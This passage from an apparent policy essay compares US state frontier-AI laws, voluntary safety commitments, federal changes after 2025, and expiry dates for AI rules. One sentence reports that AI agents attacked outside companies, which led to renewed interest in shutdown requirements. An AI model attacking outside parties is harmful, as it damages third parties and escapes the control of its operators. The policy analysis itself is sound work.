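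| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Publishing a safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; one independent audit | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which was in the legislature's version | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | A framework, reports on new models and outside checks | Compulsory annual audits, with full reports to the state | Lawsuits by private citizens | Mostly 1 January 2028 |
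| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | Assessment by outside experts | State approval for qualified auditors | Any duty to have an audit; a standing safety commission | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 May |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Assessment by outside experts | A public register of auditors and rules on their independence | A 12-month wait before an auditor could take a job with a company it had audited | Register due by 1 December 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from 2029 |

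SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which is a bigger change than it looks because breaking a published promise can now lead to a fine. But each company still writes its own framework and can limit its obligations by promising little. Its lawyers therefore have another reason to prefer the vague wording that already weakened many frameworks.

None of the five laws includes the most demanding promise companies made in Seoul, which was not to develop or release a model whose risks they cannot contain. Under these laws, a developer must refrain from doing so only if its own framework requires it.

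Illinois fixes a serious gap in the Accord. Auditors' full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and the public will see redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Any newcomer that grows past both limits has to comply, whether or not it has signed any agreement. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation. That is small for a company with sales of $50 billion, at 0.006 per cent of revenue, though a company could commit several violations. New York requires only a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, according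 to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

California has regulated auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly leaves audits voluntary. Companies still have a reason to get one, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm may consider an audit, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Companies may pay auditors market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 once had stricter independence rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators replaced a 12-month wait with a ban on auditors seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there later still has a reason to be lenient.

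After that summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In November he published proposals to make testing compulsory and to require companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Under the proposals, the state could also revoke auditors' licences and might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That is a good sign for continuity, but both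 men are Democrats, so it doesn't show whether the policy would survive a change of party.

A statute can also lose its force without an election that brings its opponents to power. In 2024, Colorado passed an AI law covering high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

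### Did voluntary practice help these laws or delay them?

The order of events suggests that voluntary commitments helped produce binding rules. Anthropic published a framework in 2023, companies meeting in Seoul in 2024 promised to publish their own, and California made publication compulsory in 2025. Legislators could require such a document because several already existed, and companies that had one faced little extra cost. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0. Its sponsor, Daniel Didech, said he was comfortable requiring audits because specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do them.

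Practice is less settled for those audits. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators kept the audits but delayed their start from 2027 to 2028.

Supporters of the opposite view can point to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. Two years later, after AI agents had attacked outside companies, he asked experts how to require something similar, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. California therefore lost at least two years, but it isn't clear that voluntary promises were the cause. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom said he objected to the bill because it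 applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

The evidence for delay is stronger at the federal level, where the administration has presented the Accord as self-policing and the text leaves codification for later.

Voluntary practice probably made the state laws easier to pass but also limited what they contain. Legislators mostly wrote into law what leading companies were already doing. They left out the duty to hold back a dangerous model, which companies had promised but never had to carry out. Showing that voluntary promises caused a delay would require finding a legislator whose vote depended on them, or a comparison with a similar state where companies had promised nothing.

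### What survived the change of government in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. That duty was binding, but Trump could end it immediately because a president can revoke an executive order alone.

Nobody formally cancelled the 2023 White House commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they had planned for a replacement, as the Poles had. But no federal law followed, and the new administration showed no interest in checking compliance, so no official would notice if a company stopped keeping its promises. In March 2025 Anthropic removed the commitments from its transparency page, then said after press attention that it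 still stood by them.

The US AI Safety Institute, a standing body, survived the change of leaders, though a binding order did not. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency founded in 1901, and had staff and signed agreements with developers. Its first director left in February 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a narrower mission, centred on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, on foreign AI systems, and on resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. It kept testing models from American developers. The new government was able to decide the institute's purpose, but Congress could have made that harder by setting out the institute's duties in a statute before 2025.

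### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that Trump created in October 2026 is the closest thing the Accord has to a standing body. Its job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, both to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. It must consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

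The task force may help safety most by reviewing how federal agencies learn about AI breaches, hacks and other failures, a task described in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It is also to recommend how the government could respond better, including with powers the government already has. Its report is due in February 2027.

But the task force is not a regulator, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as one. All four of its leaders have other government jobs, and Trump or his successor could dissolve it with another announcement. Its two aims may also conflict. If an auditor found that a leading model needed six more months of work, the task force would have to weigh that against the view of its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that "the risk of not being first is high."

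The Justice Department has set up its own task force as the main point of contact with Clayton's. Its duties include coordinating law enforcement on AI and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors have permanent staff and real powers, so the group could give the government's AI work more continuity, but they enforce existing law rather than the Accord.

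### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A weak early deal can become permanent because the people who benefit from it block any change, as happened with the privileges in some transition pacts. An expiry date weakens the beneficiaries' position because they then have to win a vote to keep the rule, rather than just block a vote to change it.

Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rule) to 10. In this invented example, most legislators want 8, a president who can veto any bill wants 2, and the existing rule is at 3. The president signs a new rule only if it is at least as close to 2 as the level that would result from a veto.

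| If nobody agrees on a new rule | Distance from what the president wants | Strictest rule the president accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The old rule stays at 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The old rule expires, leaving 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A stricter rule of 7 takes effect | 5 | 7 |

An expiry date therefore helps a little here, and automatic tightening helps a lot. But an expiry date can also end a good rule, because a president who wanted no rule would let the old one lapse.

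The early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for only three years. After that, states could have enforced their own laws again, so companies that wanted a single national rule would have had to return to Congress and bargain for it.

Scheduled reviews are gentler because the rule stays in force during the review, but they are easier to ignore. SB 813 directs the state agency to review its criteria for auditors "regularly" but sets no date. A firmer clause would name a date and a reviewer, and require the agency to publish its reasons if it changed nothing. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly but have set no date for deciding whether its terms are strict enough.

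Expiry dates can undermine voluntary agreements. In the repeated game described earlier, developers comply because they fear later retaliation. If they know the agreement will end for good on a certain date, nobody can punish a breach in the last period, so everybody races then. Knowing this, they have no reason to comply in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the agreement fails from the start.

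Expected renewal can prevent this. If the agreement comes up for renewal every period, doubt about renewal makes developers give the future less weight, as the risk of a decisive lead did. With *d* at 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, developers comply only if renewal is at least 56 per cent likely. A voluntary pact is therefore safer with a fixed date for revising its terms than with a fixed date on which they lapse.
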